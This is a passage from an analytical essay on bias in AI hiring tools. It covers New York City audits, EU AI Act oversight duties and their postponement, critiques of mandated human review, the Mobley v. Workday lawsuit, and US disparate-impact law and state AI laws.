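Missing information is the most common problem. In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. The city does not let auditors infer these, so applicants who leave the questions blank drop out of the calculation, as Cen and Alur (2024) discuss in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the missing applicants could make to a group's selection rate:

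selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool recommends 60% of white applicants and 54 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, so the ratio of the two selection rates is 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not state their race and all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be from 36% to 69%, depending on how many of them the tool recommended, and the ratio could be from 0.60 to 1.16. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

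The law allows audits to use invented "test data" when there are too few records of real applicants, and 16% of reports relied on it. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so they could not reveal anything about the tool. In another, every group had the same selection rate. One vendor still told the public that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

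The law has therefore produced some new public evidence, but very little of it shows an applicant whether the tool that screened her is biased. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a central public register before using a tool, and that auditors report results at the cutoffs employers actually use. They also want auditors to publish selection rates for people whose race or sex is unknown, which would narrow the range of possible ratios.

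### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, a company that sells CV-screening software would have to provide a suitable interface and instructions, and an employer that buys it would have to choose and train the recruiters who oversee it.

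In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. A provider can add a warning to the screen, but only the employer can give a recruiter fewer applications to review. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should have to address the causes they control.

Their other main criticism is that making people aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily correct it. A provider might treat Article 14 as a duty to tell people that the bias exists. Vicente and Matute's warnings had mixed results, and the one in the Joint Research Centre's experiment failed, which suggests that this would often achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, courts should read it as requiring measures that work. But they warn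 that providers might then encourage reviewers to reject too much correct advice, which would harm deployers and the people being assessed.

Enforcing such a duty would be difficult. Suppose a rejected applicant claims that the recruiter simply followed the software. One decision cannot prove this, because the recruiter might have rejected her anyway. Re-creating the hiring process as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the interface, the instructions and the time recorded for each decision. A log showing that the recruiter spent four seconds on each application would be good evidence that he did not check them, but weaker evidence that checking would have changed the result.

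These duties may not apply to some systems. Even for high-risk uses such as hiring, the Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely heavily on a system even if its provider intended it only as support.

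The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without meeting the requirements.

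The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support their learning.

It also made looking for bias easier. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race, religion and health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

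This only partly addresses one reason why biases stay hidden. Applicants still do not have to state their race, and the extended permission does not require anyone to look for bias. Organisations must also keep the data from other parties, which could make outside audits harder unless the organisations run the outsiders' tests themselves, as Amsterdam did.

### The case against requiring oversight

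Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and objects to the whole approach. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can do harm because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use and lets the agency and the vendor shift blame to the official who approved its output.

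The judges' poor record of overrides in the mid-Atlantic city supports Green's first argument, though the child-protection screeners in Allegheny County are a partial exception. The argument seems strongest where reviewers know little beyond the system's output. His argument about blame is harder to test because it depends on how agencies would have behaved without a reviewer to blame.

Green proposes oversight by institutions rather than letting algorithms decide alone. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned human review works. The public could then examine the case before the agency was allowed to go ahead. An employer could apply the same principle by running a trial with planted errors and using the tool only if recruiters caught enough of them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this kind of testing could be the "gold standard",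 but doubt that legislators would require it for every high-risk system, because of the cost.

New York's experience shows that a duty to provide evidence can be reduced to publishing a document. Amsterdam's welfare model failed in its pilot despite careful testing, so evidence from before launch is probably not enough without checks afterwards.

Human review might also be worthwhile even if it does not make decisions more accurate, because it lets people contest them. In the loan test described earlier, a model rejected a janitor because his income seemed too high. A real applicant could send payslips to a loan officer. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and, where it allows them, generally gives people the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. In a case about the German credit-scoring company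 SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends heavily on it. A lender therefore cannot necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the score.

But an appeal works best against an error that the applicant can see. The payslips would settle the question about the janitor's income, but nobody would learn that the model had approved an otherwise identical application that described him as African American.

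### Who can be sued

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers control their own hiring decisions.

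In July 2024 a federal judge in California let part of *Mobley v. Workday* go ahead. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated applicant screening to it, but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software is biased.

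The agency ruling matters because a vendor may have records from hundreds of employers, and a court can order it to disclose them. An applicant can't run a paired test on an employer's private system, and each employer sees only its own applicants. A lawsuit against the vendor also fits cases of repeated rejection like those in the pymetrics records.

Liability could also discourage companies from looking for bias, because plaintiffs could use any disparity a vendor finds as evidence against it, and a vendor that never tests its product can say it did not know. Whether this happens depends partly on how courts treat a company's efforts to test.

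### Discrimination that nobody intended

Mobley's remaining claims rely on disparate impact, the US doctrine that a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with a smaller disparity.

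A law that covered only intentional discrimination would rarely reach a hidden bias.

The Trump administration has moved against the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, then told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal funding, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules.

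The administration argues that the doctrine treats a statistical gap as proof of wrongdoing and pushes employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. Fear of lawsuits can lead employers to discriminate. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who passed. The language models that favour women or Black candidates may be another example of overcorrection.

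Supporters reply that a gap is only the start of a case, because the employer can defend a test that predicts performance. In *Griggs*, the company required a high-school diploma for jobs that employees without one were already doing well. Supporters also argue that intent is a poor standard for software, because qualified people from one group would have no remedy if a model rejected them without anyone intending it to.

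Much of the disagreement is about who should have to explain a gap. Critics worry that employers who have done nothing wrong will have to pay experts to prove it, while supporters worry that applicants can't find out what caused the gap because the employer and the vendor have all the data. For AI hiring tools, the supporters' concern seems stronger, at least when the vendor has never tested the tool on real applicants.

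An executive order cannot repeal a law passed by Congress, so private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue. But few applicants can afford to sue, and a federal investigation used to be the main alternative.

### What the states have done

Some states have gone in the opposite direction. Amendments in force in Illinois since 1 January 2026 require employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. They also prohibit discriminatory uses of AI (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), including those that discriminate in effect, whatever the employer intended. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that apply to automated hiring tools.

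Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024 that would require developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature later postponed its start date from February to June 2026 and continued to debate whether to narrow it. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and he claimed in the order that Colorado's could force models to give false results to avoid unequal outcomes.

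California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, make clear that the state's discrimination law applies to automated systems. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test, although a test that finds bias will help them only if they respond to it.

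The state's separate privacy rules, which employers must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. A recruiter who accepts a score without opening the CV would not meet that standard, but an employer in New York City might cite the same recruiter as its reason for not needing an audit.
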